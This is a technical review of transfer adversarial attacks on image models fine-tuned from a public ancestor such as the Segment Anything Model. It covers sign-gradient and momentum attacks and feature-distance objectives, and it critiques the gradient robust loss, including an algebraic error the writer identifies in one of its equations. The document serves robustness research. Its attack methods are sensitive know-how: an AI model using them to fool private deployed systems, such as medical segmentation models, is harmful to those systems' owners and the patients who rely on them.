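# Adversarial perturbations that survive fine-tuning: gradient robust losses and their alternatives

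## Attacking a fine-tuned model through its public ancestor

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that an attacker computes to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. In an image, the perturbation slightly raises or lowers the colour values of each pixel, and a person usually doesn't notice the difference. The most direct way to compute a perturbation requires the model's weights, the numbers set during training, which owners of private models keep secret. But many private models begin as copies of public ones. For example, a hospital might download a large public image model and fine-tune it, meaning train it further, on its own scans. An attacker can download the same public model, compute a perturbation on it, and submit the perturbed image to the hospital's model.

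Whether an attack through the public ancestor works depends on how much fine-tuning has changed the model. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proposed a "gradient robust loss", an objective for computing perturbations designed to withstand that change. Other researchers have tried different methods. Judging any of them requires knowing how the basic attack works and what fine-tuning does to a model.

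### The sign-gradient attack

Given an image $x$, the attacker looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that maximizes a loss $\mathcal{L}$, a number that grows as the model's output gets worse. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed to any pixel. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255. On that scale, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, kept $\epsilon$ at 16 or below for most of their experiments, because people perceive such changes as slight noise, if at all. Xia and colleagues use a budget of 10, about 4% of the range.

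*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why such small changes matter. The model's output is a weighted sum $w^\top x$, so adding $\delta$ to the input adds $w^\top \delta$ to the output. The $\delta$ that raises the output most within the budget moves every input value by the full $\epsilon$, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. If the input has $n$ values and the weights have average magnitude $m$, the output grows by $\epsilon m n$. For fixed $\epsilon$ and $m$, this increase is proportional to $n$, which is about 3.1 million for a colour image of 1024 by 1024 pixels.

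Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesised that they behave linearly enough for the same recipe to damage them, with the gradient of the loss in place of $w$. (The gradient lists, for each pixel value, how fast the loss rises as that value rises.) Their fast gradient sign method takes one step, $\delta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L})$. Kurakin and colleagues turned it into a series of smaller steps, recomputing the gradient each time:

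$$\delta_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{\epsilon}\big\{\delta_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}\mathcal{L}(x+\delta_t)\big)\big\}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the clipping operation pulls any value outside the budget back to its limit. The sign function discards the gradient's magnitudes, so two models whose gradients agree in sign at every pixel would produce identical steps. Therefore, only flipped signs weaken an attack computed on the wrong model.

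The iterative attack is very strong on the model that supplies the gradients but much weaker on others. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, computed perturbations on Inception v3, an image classifier, and tested them on separately trained classifiers. The iterative attack fooled Inception v3 100% of the time, but Inception v4 only 22.8% of the time and a 152-layer ResNet 16.2%. The cruder one-step attack fooled those two more often (28.2% and 25.3%). Dong and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which greedy steps settle into a poor local maximum specific to one model.

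Their remedy was momentum. The attack keeps a running sum $g$ of past gradients and steps along the sign of that sum:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_{\delta}\mathcal{L}(x+\delta_t)}{\|\nabla_{\delta}\mathcal{L}(x+\delta_t)\|_1}, \qquad \delta_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{\epsilon}\{\delta_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\}$$

The factor $\mu$ sets how slowly old gradients fade, and the division puts gradients from different steps on the same scale. This method, the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM), raised the two transfer rates to 48.8% and 35.6% while still fooling Inception v3 every time. It is the usual baseline in this literature.

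When comparing papers, it matters whether the step size allows the perturbation to exceed its budget $\epsilon$. Dong and colleagues use $\alpha = \epsilon/T$ for $T$ steps, so the perturbation can never exceed the budget and needs no clipping. Xia and colleagues take ten steps of size 2 under a budget of 10, so without clipping a pixel could change by 20. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) points out, for a related attack, that clipping becomes necessary when the step size is unrestricted.

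### Surrogate and victim

The attacker computes the perturbation on one model, the surrogate, and uses it to attack a private model, the victim. In the classic experiments, the two are trained separately but on the same dataset and for the same task, such as sorting ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. The surrogate therefore has the same loss and kind of output as the victim, and differs only in its weights and perhaps its architecture.

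Much of this is reversed when the victim is fine-tuned from the surrogate. Unlike a separately trained model, the victim started with the surrogate's weights. In *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) call this "quasi-white-box" when most of the network stays unchanged. In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the victim's weights. But the attacker no longer knows what the victim is used for. Its owner may have trained it on private data for a different task, with a different output head (the last layers, which turn internal features into an answer).

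Shared ancestry does not guarantee that an attack will transfer. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024) report in *Downstream Transfer Attack* that strong attacks overfit the surrogate in this setting too, because fine-tuning often changes the parameters substantially.

### What fine-tuning leaves unchanged

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. In the notation of *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), training starts at the public weights $\Phi_0$ and ends at $\Phi_0 + \Delta\Phi$, where $\Delta\Phi$ has as many entries as $\Phi_0$. The weights may stay close to $\Phi_0$, but the procedure doesn't guarantee it.

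LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is the cheaper method that Hu and colleagues introduced. It freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices beside it:

$$h = W_0 x + BAx$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is far smaller than $d or k$. Training starts with $B$ at zero, so the layer initially computes exactly what it did in the surrogate. After training, the owner can add $BA$ to $W_0$ and deploy a single matrix. *BaLoRA* (2026) describes the same routine.

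Although LoRA keeps $W_0$ frozen during training, merging the update generally changes every entry of the matrix. For a 768 × 768 matrix and a rank of 4, $A$ and $B$ together hold 6,144 trained numbers, about 1% of the 589,824 in $W_0$, yet their product will generally alter all of them. LoRA limits the number of directions in which the change can act. $A$ responds to only four input directions, so for any input orthogonal to all four, the merged matrix gives the same output as the surrogate's.

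Adapters are small trainable networks that the owner inserts into or alongside the frozen layers. They usually contain a nonlinear function, so the owner cannot merge them into the original matrices, which keep their exact values in the deployed model. But each frozen layer after the first adapter receives different inputs than it did in the surrogate, so its outputs and gradients also differ. For an attacker, adding components therefore amounts to changing the weights. Still, Zheng and colleagues found that methods such as LoRA and adapters left downstream models more vulnerable to transferred perturbations than full fine-tuning did.

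### The Segment Anything Model and its descendants

Much of the evidence on the gradient robust loss comes from models fine-tuned from a single public model, the Segment Anything Model (SAM). Mintun, Ravi and colleagues (2023) introduced SAM in *Segment Anything* and released it under a permissive open licence. They trained it on 11 million images with over a billion masks, each marking the pixels that belong to one object. Producing masks is known as segmentation, and the user shows SAM what to segment with a prompt, such as a click or a box.

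SAM has three parts. The image encoder, a large vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches), turns a 1024 by 1024 image into a 64 by 64 grid of feature vectors with 256 numbers each. The prompt encoder turns a click or box into vectors of the same length. The mask decoder combines the two and outputs masks, three of them when a single click is ambiguous, as between a shirt and the person wearing it. The decoder is much smaller than the image encoder and needs less than 1% of its computation. *Prompt Engineering in Segment Anything Model* (2025), a survey, treats this design as the basis of many later variants.

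Xia and colleagues attacked models adapted from SAM in two projects. *Customized Segment Anything Model for Medical Image Segmentation* (Zhang and Liu, 2023) adapted SAM to label organs in abdominal CT scans. *SAM Fails to Segment Anything?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) adapted it to find shadows and, separately, camouflaged animals and objects.

| | Medical victim | Shadow and camouflage victims |
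| --- | --- | --- |
| Image encoder | SAM's smallest (ViT-B), frozen, with rank-4 LoRA on the query and value matrices | SAM's largest (ViT-H), frozen, with adapters feeding each transformer layer |
| Prompts | None in use; a default embedding, fine-tuned | None |
| Mask decoder | Fine-tuned; one mask per class (eight organs and background) | Starts from SAM's weights, then tuned |
| Training loss | Cross-entropy and Dice | Balanced cross-entropy (shadow); cross-entropy and overlap loss (camouflage) |

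Chen and colleagues initialise the decoder with SAM's weights, and Zhang and Liu fine-tune SAM's decoder after slightly modifying its last stage. Xia and colleagues therefore overstate how much these victim models differ from SAM when they write, in their problem statement, that owners typically train the prompt encoder and decoder from scratch. An attack aimed at SAM's own masks might still partly work on these models, but the attacker cannot count on it, since an owner could attach any decoder.

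The encoder is the safer target. Whatever decoder the owner attaches, it receives the picture only through the encoder's features, so serious damage to those features should reach the output for any task. The attacker therefore replaces the unknown task loss with feature distance, the distance between the encoder's outputs for the clean and the perturbed image:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \big\| E_s(x+\delta) - E_s(x) \big\|$$

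where $E_s$ is the surrogate's encoder. This needs no label and no head, and the sign-gradient attack or MI-FGSM can maximise it like any other loss. (It does need a starting perturbation other than zero, since at zero the distance is at its minimum and offers no useful direction. Zheng and colleagues start from random noise.) An attacker can also measure the distance at earlier layers.

Feature distance can fail as a proxy for damage to the mask, because a decoder may be insensitive to some directions in feature space. A perturbation along those directions could move the features a long way and leave the mask intact.

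### What the attacker knows

Xia and colleagues define the attacker's problem as follows. Let $f_\tau$ be the victim, fine-tuned for an unknown task $\tau$ with loss $\mathcal{L}_\tau$. The attacker wants

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \mathcal{L}_\tau\big(f_\tau(x),\, f_\tau(x+\delta)\big)$$

but must compute $\delta$ from the surrogate and the image $x$ alone. The attacker has the surrogate's architecture and all its weights, and also holds the particular image to be perturbed. The victim's weights, its training data, its task, its loss and its head are all unknown. Any wrong output counts as success, since an attacker who does not know the task can hardly aim for a particular wrong answer.

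The attacker also does not refine the perturbation by watching the victim's responses. Xia and colleagues note that attacks that do so take thousands of queries and are conspicuous. In the nearly identical threat model of Zheng and colleagues, the attacker interacts with the victim only by submitting the finished image.

An attacker who holds the image has an advantage over those in earlier attacks on fine-tuned models, who were assumed to have no downstream images and so had to build one universal perturbation for all of them. Zhou and colleagues separate attackers who have both the public encoder and its pre-training data from those who have only the encoder. Maximising feature distance on a given image requires only the encoder. The full attack of Xia and colleagues also requires data, because it starts from a perturbation that they learned from 20,000 images, half of them from SAM's training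 set. That set is open to researchers, so the extra requirement is modest.

The attacker also has to pick the right ancestor. SAM comes in three sizes. When Xia and colleagues computed MI-FGSM perturbations on the smallest, its mean average precision (a standard accuracy score for segmentation) fell to 1.24, but the largest still scored 24.20 on the same images.

### Three gaps between surrogate and victim

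The attacker wants to raise the victim's task loss but in practice raises the surrogate's feature distance. This substitutes the surrogate for the victim and feature distance for task loss. Each substitution creates a gap between what the attacker optimizes and what the attacker wants, and the choice of image can create another.

An attack that uses feature distance in place of the task loss ignores the victim's new head and new loss. These can be the only differences between surrogate and victim. If the owner trains only a new head and leaves the encoder untouched, both models compute identical features, so the feature distance the attacker measures is exact for the victim too. Zhou and colleagues tested something close to this by training only a linear classifier for traffic signs on top of pre-trained encoders. They included perturbed images in the training to harden the classifier, but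 two published attacks still succeeded more than half the time on average.

Using the surrogate's encoder in place of the victim's ignores the weight change from fine-tuning, and the gradient robust loss addresses this gap. Even small trained additions can have a large effect. When Zhang and Liu froze the encoder and fine-tuned the rest, their medical model scored 67.95 on the Dice measure of overlap with the true organ outlines, where 100 is perfect. With rank-4 LoRA in the encoder, it scored 81.88.

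Another difficulty is that SAM was trained on photographs, and a CT scan is unlike any of them. The attacker computes the perturbation on the scan itself, but the surrogate's features for the scan may be poor, and the owner has trained the victim to treat such images differently. A starting perturbation learned from photographs is also less likely to work on a scan.

Experiments on real victims tend to mix these gaps. Xia and colleagues compared the feature distance that MI-FGSM produced in SAM with the distance that the same perturbed images produced in each victim. The distance dropped sharply for the medical and shadow victims but hardly at all for the camouflage victim. They attributed the camouflage result to its images and task being close to SAM's original ones. That is plausible, and the shadow and camouflage victims share an encoder size and an adapter design. But Chen and colleagues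 trained the shadow model for 90 passes over 1,330 images and the camouflage model for 20 passes over about 4,000, with different losses. The shadow model's adapters may have moved its features further, in which case some of the drop came from the weight change rather than the images.

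## How a change of weights changes the direction of attack

An attacker who uses the surrogate's gradient pushes each pixel in the direction that would worsen the surrogate's performance, but the victim's gradient might point the other way. Xia and colleagues call the difference between the two update directions the deviation. Their Proposition 1 expresses the deviation in terms of the weight change and is the basis for their gradient robust loss. The derivation takes a few lines of calculus, but it assumes the two models are more alike than they usually are, and it does not quantify the deviation.

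### Deriving the deviation

Split the surrogate's encoder into $m$ modules that run one after another, such as the layers of a transformer. Module $i$ has weights $\phi^i$ and computes a function $f^i_{\phi^i}$ of the previous module's output:

$$y^i = f^i_{\phi^i}(y^{i-1}), \qquad y^0 = x + \delta$$

Xia and colleagues write the input simply as the image, but it has to be the perturbed image.

Fine-tuning for the unknown task $\tau$ changes the weights of module $i$ by $\Delta\phi^i_\tau$. Write $y^i_\tau$ for the outputs of the victim's modules, starting from the same image, so $y^0_\tau = y^0$. Each fine-tuned module equals the old module plus a correction $h^i$:

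$$y^i_\tau = f^i_{\phi^i+\Delta\phi^i_\tau}(y^{i-1}_\tau) = f^i_{\phi^i}(y^{i-1}_\tau) + h^i(y^{i-1}_\tau)$$

The correction is the new module's output minus what the old module would have output for the same input, so we have not assumed anything yet. The attacker doesn't know the correction.

The next ingredient is the Jacobian of a module, the matrix that lists how fast each output value rises as each input value rises. Let $J_i$ be the Jacobian of the old module $i$ and $H_i$ the Jacobian of $h^i$, both at the victim's activations $y^{i-1}_\tau$ (activations are the values that pass between modules). The fine-tuned module then has Jacobian $J_i + H_i$. By the chain rule, the gradient of a loss $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to the image is the gradient with respect to the final features, $\nabla\mathcal{L}(y^m_\tau)$, multiplied by the Jacobians from the last module back to the first:

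$$g_v = \nabla\mathcal{L}(y^m_\tau)\,(J_m+H_m)\cdots(J_1+H_1)$$

For the surrogate, Xia and colleagues use the same expression without the corrections:

$$\hat g_s = \nabla\mathcal{L}(y^m_\tau)\,J_m\cdots J_1$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives Proposition 1:

$$D = g_v - \hat g_s = \nabla\mathcal{L}(y^m_\tau)\left[\prod_{i}(J_i+H_i) - \prod_{i}J_i\right]$$

Both products run from module $m$ on the left to module 1 on the right. Changing the order of the matrices would generally change the result.

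Nobody computes these products in full. SAM's encoder turns about 3.1 million input values into about 1 million feature values, so its complete Jacobian would have over 3 trillion entries. Backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients, instead starts from $\nabla\mathcal{L}$ and passes a single vector back through one module at a time. The surrogate's gradient therefore takes little compute, but an attacker can't calculate $D$ because it depends on every unknown $H_i$.

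### First-order and higher-order terms

With two modules, multiplying out the brackets leaves three terms:

$$(J_2+H_2)(J_1+H_1) - J_2J_1 = H_2J_1 + J_2H_1 + H_2H_1$$

The first two are first-order terms, each with one changed module and one old one. The last is second-order because it multiplies two changes. With $m$ modules there are $2^m - 1$ terms, $m$ of them first-order. An encoder split into twelve modules has 4,095 terms, of which only 12 are first-order.

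Suppose each module takes one number and returns one number, so that its Jacobian is a slope. Let the old slopes be 2 and 3, let fine-tuning change them by +0.5 and −1, and let the loss gradient be 1. The surrogate's gradient is 2 × 3 = 6 and the victim's is 2.5 × 2 = 5, so the deviation is −1. The first-order terms contribute 0.5 × 3 + 2 × (−1) = −0.5, and the second-order term contributes 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5, so keeping only the first-order terms would give half of the deviation.

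Dropping the higher-order terms is much safer when the changes are small. If each of twelve slopes grows by 1%, their product grows by 12.7%, and the first-order terms account for 12 points of that. If each grows by 10%, the product grows by 214%, and the first-order terms account for only 120 points. This matters for the gradient robust loss because Xia and colleagues derive it from a noise model after dropping the model's higher-order terms.

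### Why small deviations matter to a sign step

In the example with slopes 2 and 3, the deviation does not hurt a sign-gradient attack. The gradients, 6 and 5, are both positive, so the attacker moves the input the same way on either model. Proposition 1 compares gradients before the attack takes their signs. A deviation changes the step at a pixel only if it has the opposite sign to the surrogate's gradient there and a larger magnitude.

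Consider an image with two pixel values. The surrogate's gradient is (1.0, 0.1) and the victim's is (1.2, −0.2), so the deviation is (0.2, −0.3). The two gradients point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.965 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular), but their second components have opposite signs. An attacker who follows the surrogate's signs raises both pixel values, which increases the victim's loss by 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0 per unit of step size. Raising the first value and lowering the second would increase the loss by 1.2 + 0.2 = 1.4.

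The attacker thus loses 29% of the possible gain, although the cosine is only 3.5% short of perfect. The cosine is the right measure for a different kind of attack. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) shows that if a limit applies to the perturbation's overall Euclidean length, the cosine is exactly the fraction of the victim's possible loss increase that a transferred step achieves, as long as the loss is close to linear. With a limit on each pixel, the best possible gain is the sum of the absolute values in the victim's gradient, and every wrong sign costs twice the absolute value at that pixel:

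$$\text{gain} = \alpha\Big(\sum_j |g_{v,j}| \;-\; 2\!\!\sum_{j:\ \text{wrong sign}}\!\! |g_{v,j}|\Big)$$

Here $g_{v,j}$ is the victim's gradient at pixel value $j$. If the pixel values with the wrong sign account for half of the first sum, the step does not change the victim's loss, and if they account for more than half, the step lowers it.

With many pixels, the cosine can be close to 1 even when the surrogate's sign step greatly reduces the victim's loss. Suppose one pixel value has gradient 1 on both models, and a million others have gradient 0.0001 on the surrogate and −0.0001 on the victim. The cosine is still 0.98, but the surrogate's sign step changes the victim's loss by −99 per unit of step size, when +101 was possible. Real gradients are unlikely to be this lopsided, but the example shows why a high cosine is weak reassurance for an attacker who uses signs. Tiny errors at a million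 pixels barely affect the cosine, but the sign function turns each of them into a full-sized step in the wrong direction.

A low cosine is equally poor evidence that an attack will fail. The gradients (1.0, 0.1) and (0.1, 1.0) have a cosine of only 0.198 but the same signs, so the transferred step is the best one available. Xia and colleagues write that the cosine between SAM's gradient and a fine-tuned model's is far below 1, but that doesn't mean many signs are wrong.

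Taking the sign of a gradient changes the attack's direction even before the attack reaches another model. In *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods*, Cheng, Song and colleagues (2021) derive the cosine between a gradient and its sign vector. It equals the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, divided by $\sqrt{n}$ times the gradient's Euclidean length, where $n$ is the number of pixel values. For the surrogate's gradient of (1.0, 0.1), the cosine is 0.77, an angle of about 39 degrees. They replaced the sign with a rescaled gradient and report that this improved untargeted attacks on unseen models by 9.5% on average.

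The two-pixel example shows how keeping the magnitudes can help with transfer. A step of (1, 0.1) respects the same limit per pixel as the sign step of (1, 1). On the surrogate it gains less, 1.01 against 1.1. On the victim it gains more, 1.18 against 1.0, because it hardly moves the pixel whose sign was in doubt. The sign step is the best choice on the model that supplied the gradient, and that is exactly the model the attacker doesn't care about. (Cheng and colleagues match the Euclidean length of the sign step, which lets some pixels move further than $\alpha$ in one step, so part of their improvement may come from that.)

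Repeating the step can make the errors worse. With the step size of 2 and budget of 10 used by Xia and colleagues, a pixel whose perturbation starts at zero and gets the wrong sign every time reaches the wrong end of its range after five steps. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) describes the same problem in attacks on multimodal language models, where the part of the gradient specific to the surrogate persists from step to step and sign updates accumulate it. Momentum averages out errors that fluctuate between steps, but it can't be relied on here because the weight change behind the deviation is the same at every step.

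### What the formula leaves out

The expression $\hat g_s$ is not the gradient that the attacker computes. It passes the victim's activations through the surrogate's modules, and the attacker never sees those activations. When the attacker runs the surrogate, module $i$ receives $y^{i-1}$, not $y^{i-1}_\tau$. The two agree at the first module, which receives the image itself, but generally differ after the first module that fine-tuning has changed. The full difference between the victim's gradient and the attacker's gradient $g_s$ therefore has two parts:

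$$g_v - g_s = \underbrace{(g_v - \hat g_s)}_{D,\ \text{Proposition 1}} + \underbrace{(\hat g_s - g_s)}_{\text{left out}}$$

Proposition 1 can leave out the entire deviation. Suppose the first module doubles its input, the second squares it, and fine-tuning only adds 1 to the first module's output. The correction $h^1$ is then the constant 1, which has zero slope, so Proposition 1 gives a deviation of zero. But for an input of 1, the surrogate computes $(2x)^2$ and has gradient 8, while the victim computes $(2x+1)^2$ and has gradient 12. The gradients differ because the added constant changes the second module's input from 2 to 3, where the squaring function is steeper.

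If every module were linear, its Jacobian would be the same at all activations and this problem would disappear. In real networks, the error depends on how quickly the Jacobians change between the surrogate's activations and the victim's, which is one reason to expect smooth surrogates to do better. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) found that a surrogate's smoothness and the similarity of its gradients to the victim's largely determine how well attacks transfer, and that there is a trade-off between the two.

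One can repair this part of the formula by redefining $H_i$ as the victim's Jacobian at the victim's activations minus the surrogate's Jacobian at the surrogate's activations. The difference of two products then covers both effects. But $H_i$ now depends on the changes in all the earlier modules as well as the change in module $i$.

Proposition 1 also uses the same outer gradient, $\nabla\mathcal{L}(y^m_\tau)$, for both models. But the outer gradients can differ even if the loss is feature distance for both, because they depend on how far and in which directions each model's features have moved. An exception is a loss that sums the absolute feature differences. Its gradient contains only the signs of those differences, so the outer gradients match whenever all the signs match.

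The mismatch is larger if $\mathcal{L}$ stands for the victim's task loss, which is what the attacker wants to raise. The victim's outer gradient then passes back through the victim's own head, which the attacker has never seen. I think the charitable reading is that Proposition 1 covers only the encoder's share of the problem. On that reading, $D$ isn't the distance from the best possible attack on the victim's task, although Xia and colleagues describe it as a deviation from the optimal solution.

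The derivation also places no restriction on $h$, so the formula holds for two separately trained encoders with the same architecture as well as for a model and its fine-tuned copy. The formula does not imply Xia and colleagues' claims that the weight change leads to a "great deviation" and that a deviation is inevitable. For example, if fine-tuning changes slopes of 2 and 3 to 3 and 2, their product is still 6 and there is no deviation. Such exact cancellation would be very unlikely in a network with millions of weights, so in practice some deviation will exist, but its size has to be measured.

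*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* reports that a shift in the training data makes a surrogate's gradients less similar to the victim's. Fine-tuning SAM on CT scans involves such a shift, so it may move the model's gradients further from SAM's than fine-tuning on photographs would.

Proving that a particular loss transfers better takes stronger assumptions. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) proves this for a targeted attack, assuming a favourable relation between the surrogate's and victim's gradients and covering one ordinary gradient step from a shared starting point. Proposition 1 also concerns a single point, whereas the attack takes ten sign steps. *The Scissors Effect* (Jiang and Chen, 2026) lists gradient alignment at the clean image, another single-point measurement, as consistent with its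 explanation of transfer but not as direct support for it.

### LoRA, full fine-tuning and an unchanged encoder

How much of this matters for a given victim depends on how its owner trained it.

| | LoRA in the encoder | Full fine-tuning | Unchanged encoder, new head |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New module = old module + $h$ | Yes; $h(v)=BAv$ for one adapted matrix | Yes; $h$ can take any form | Yes; $h = 0$ |
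| Same activations in both models | Only up to the first changed layer | Only up to the first changed layer | Yes |
| Same outer gradient, for feature distance | Not in general | Not in general | Yes |
| Same outer gradient, for task loss | Not in general | Not in general | Not in general |
| Restriction on $H_i$ | Low rank for each adapted matrix; any size | None | Zero |

LoRA comes closest to giving $h$ a known form. If the module is a single adapted matrix, its old Jacobian is $W_0$ and the correction's Jacobian is $BA$, whatever the activations. In the medical victim, however, the outputs of the adapted matrices go into the attention calculation, which sets how much each image patch draws on the others. That calculation is nonlinear, so its Jacobian changes with the activations. If the module is a whole transformer layer, $h$ is therefore neither linear nor low-rank.

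The low rank also limits the error in the gradient, since a rank-4 correction to one matrix can alter the gradient flowing back through it in at most four directions for each patch. The error can still be large, because the rank does not limit the size of the entries of $B$ and $A$. After passing back through the earlier layers, the error can also change the gradient's sign at any pixel.

A module with an adapter can still be written as the old module plus a correction $h$, but $h$ depends on where the adapter sits. If the adapter's output is added after a frozen layer, $h$ is that output. In the shadow and camouflage victims, the adapters feed into each layer, so $h$ is the frozen layer's output with the adapter's contribution minus its output without it, and depends on the frozen weights as well as the trained ones.

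Full fine-tuning has no such structure. Every module may change in every direction, and if the changes are large, higher-order terms also become important. Zheng and colleagues found that fully fine-tuned models resisted transferred attacks better than models with LoRA or adapters. This is consistent with a larger deviation under full fine-tuning but does not prove it, since a victim model can also resist because its own gradient is small or because its head does not use the features that moved.

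If the encoder is unchanged, every $H_i$ is zero, and Proposition 1 correctly gives no deviation for feature distance. The task loss still depends on the new head. *From Pretrain to Pain* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) restates the proposition for video models and adds a formula for this case, in which the deviation comes entirely from the change in the head. The formula treats the victim's head as an altered version of a public one, so it does not apply if the owner has attached a head with a different number of outputs, because there is no matching public head to subtract.

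## The gradient robust loss, step by step

The deviation depends on a weight change that the attacker cannot see, so Xia and colleagues replace it with random noise. Their gradient robust loss, $\mathcal{L}_{GR}$, takes the difference that a perturbation makes to the surrogate's final features, adds randomly weighted differences from its intermediate features, and measures the size of the total. They derive this loss from Proposition 1 in equations 16 to 18. Equation 17 contains an algebraic error. Unlike equations 16 and 17, equation 18 also rewards, on average, damage to the intermediate features themselves.

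### Noise in place of the weight change

Equation 16 takes the victim's gradient from Proposition 1 and replaces each unknown $H_i$ with a random multiple of the surrogate's own Jacobian $J_i$:

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}(y^m)\,(J_m+\xi_m J_m)\cdots(J_1+\xi_1 J_1)$$

Here $\xi_i$ is Gaussian noise with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. (Xia and colleagues write the noise as an epsilon, which would clash with the perturbation budget.) Neither the paper's main text nor its appendix gives a value for $\mu$ or $\sigma^2$. Zero is the natural choice for the mean, since any other value would assume that fine-tuning tends to strengthen every module or weaken every module. The variance has no natural value, so anyone reproducing the results has to look for it in the released code.

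How much equation 16 assumes depends on whether $\xi_i$ is one number or many. If it is a single number for each module, the noisy gradient is the surrogate's ordinary gradient multiplied by $(1+\xi_1)(1+\xi_2)\cdots(1+\xi_m)$. If this multiplier is positive, it changes none of the gradient's signs, so the noise has no effect on a sign step or on MI-FGSM, which rescales each gradient before adding it to the running sum. If it is negative, every sign flips and the step goes the wrong way. With $\sigma = 0.1$ this practically never happens, but with $\sigma = 1$ and twelve modules it would happen about 49% of the time.

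Xia and colleagues seem to have many numbers in mind, since they give the noise the same dimension as the Jacobian of $h$. Each entry of $J_i$ then gets its own random multiplier, which changes the gradient's direction. But an entry that is zero stays zero. If a module's output in the surrogate doesn't depend on some input feature, the noise can't change that, but fine-tuning can. LoRA, for example, adds a matrix $BA$ that need not be proportional to $W_0$, either entry by entry or as a whole.

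Sampling this noise directly is also infeasible. Between two transformer layers, SAM's smallest encoder has a 64 by 64 grid with 768 numbers at each position, about 3.1 million in all, so the Jacobian of one layer has almost 10 trillion entries. Adding noise to the surrogate's weights would be a practical way to randomise the Jacobians, but Xia and colleagues instead simplify the expression until the noise multiplies features, which are much smaller than the Jacobians.

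### The factors missing from equation 17

The simplification starts by dropping every term that contains two or more noise factors. If each $\xi_i$ is a single number, the correct result is

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}(y^m)\Big(J_m\cdots J_1+\sum_{i=1}^{m}\xi_i\,J_m\cdots J_1\Big)$$

Every term contains all $m$ Jacobians, because the noise in module $i$ multiplies a Jacobian that was already in the product. Equation 17 is different:

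$$\nabla\mathcal{L}(y^m)\Big(J_m\cdots J_1+\sum_{i=1}^{m}\xi_i\,J_{i-1}\cdots J_1\Big)$$

The noise term for module $i$ now includes Jacobians only up to module $i-1$. It is missing $J_i$, which the noise was meant to multiply, and $J_{i+1}$ to $J_m$, the Jacobians of the modules that a change in module $i$ must pass through to reach the output. For $i=1$, the term contains only the noise.

The two-module example with slopes 2 and 3 shows how large the discrepancy is. The loss gradient is again 1, and the noise is 0.1 in the first module and −0.2 in the second.

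| Expression | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Surrogate's gradient without noise | 2 × 3 | 6 |
| Equation 16 | (2 × 1.1) × (3 × 0.8) | 5.28 |
| Its correct first-order expansion | 6 + 0.1 × 6 − 0.2 × 6 | 5.4 |
| Equation 17 | 6 + 0.1 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 | 5.7 |

Dropping the second-order term introduces an error of 0.12, which is ordinary for an approximation. The change from 5.4 to 5.7, however, is a mistake. The first module should contribute 0.6 but contributes only 0.1, and the second should contribute −1.2 but contributes only −0.4. Equation 17 therefore keeps only half of the noise's first-order effect, −0.3 instead of −0.6.

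The formula is the same in Xia and colleagues' preprint and in their NeurIPS paper, so it isn't a typesetting error in one of them. Confusing two noise models might explain it. If the noise were added to the Jacobian, with $H_i = \xi_i$ instead of $\xi_i J_i$, the first-order term for module $i$ would be $J_m\cdots J_{i+1}\,\xi_i\,J_{i-1}\cdots J_1$. The noise term in equation 17 ends in the same product and would be missing only the later Jacobians.

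The error makes the noise more useful. With one number per module, the correct expansion only rescales the gradient, so it would leave a sign step unchanged. The shortened products in equation 17 generally point in different directions from the full gradient, so adding them at random can change the signs of its entries.

The attack can still work, because the experiments depend on what the released code computes, which need not match the printed formulas. But the derivation can't explain why the attack works.

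### From a direction to a loss

Equations 16 and 17 describe a direction in which to change the image. To use standard software, the attacker needs a loss whose gradient is something like that direction. Write $d^i$ for the difference between the surrogate's module-$i$ outputs for the perturbed image and for the clean one. Equation 18 is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{GR}=\Big\|\,d^m+\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i=1}^{m-1}\xi_i\,d^i\,\Big\|_p$$

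(The printed version applies each module to its own output and labels the features with the victim's subscript. The algorithm in the same paper computes the loss from the surrogate's features for the image with and without the perturbation, which is the only reading an attacker could carry out.)

The gradient of $d^i$ with respect to the pixels is the product $J_i\cdots J_1$, so a weighted sum of these differences has a gradient that resembles equation 17 but is not the same. The product now includes $J_i$, which equation 17 lacked, but still omits the later Jacobians. The term that put bare noise on the pixels is gone, along with one of the $m$ noise draws, and the factor $1/(m-1)$ is new. In the two-module example, the expression inside the norm has gradient 6 + 0.1 × 2 = 6.2. Equation 16 lowered the gradient from 6 to 5.28, whereas equation 18 raises it because it never uses the −0.2.

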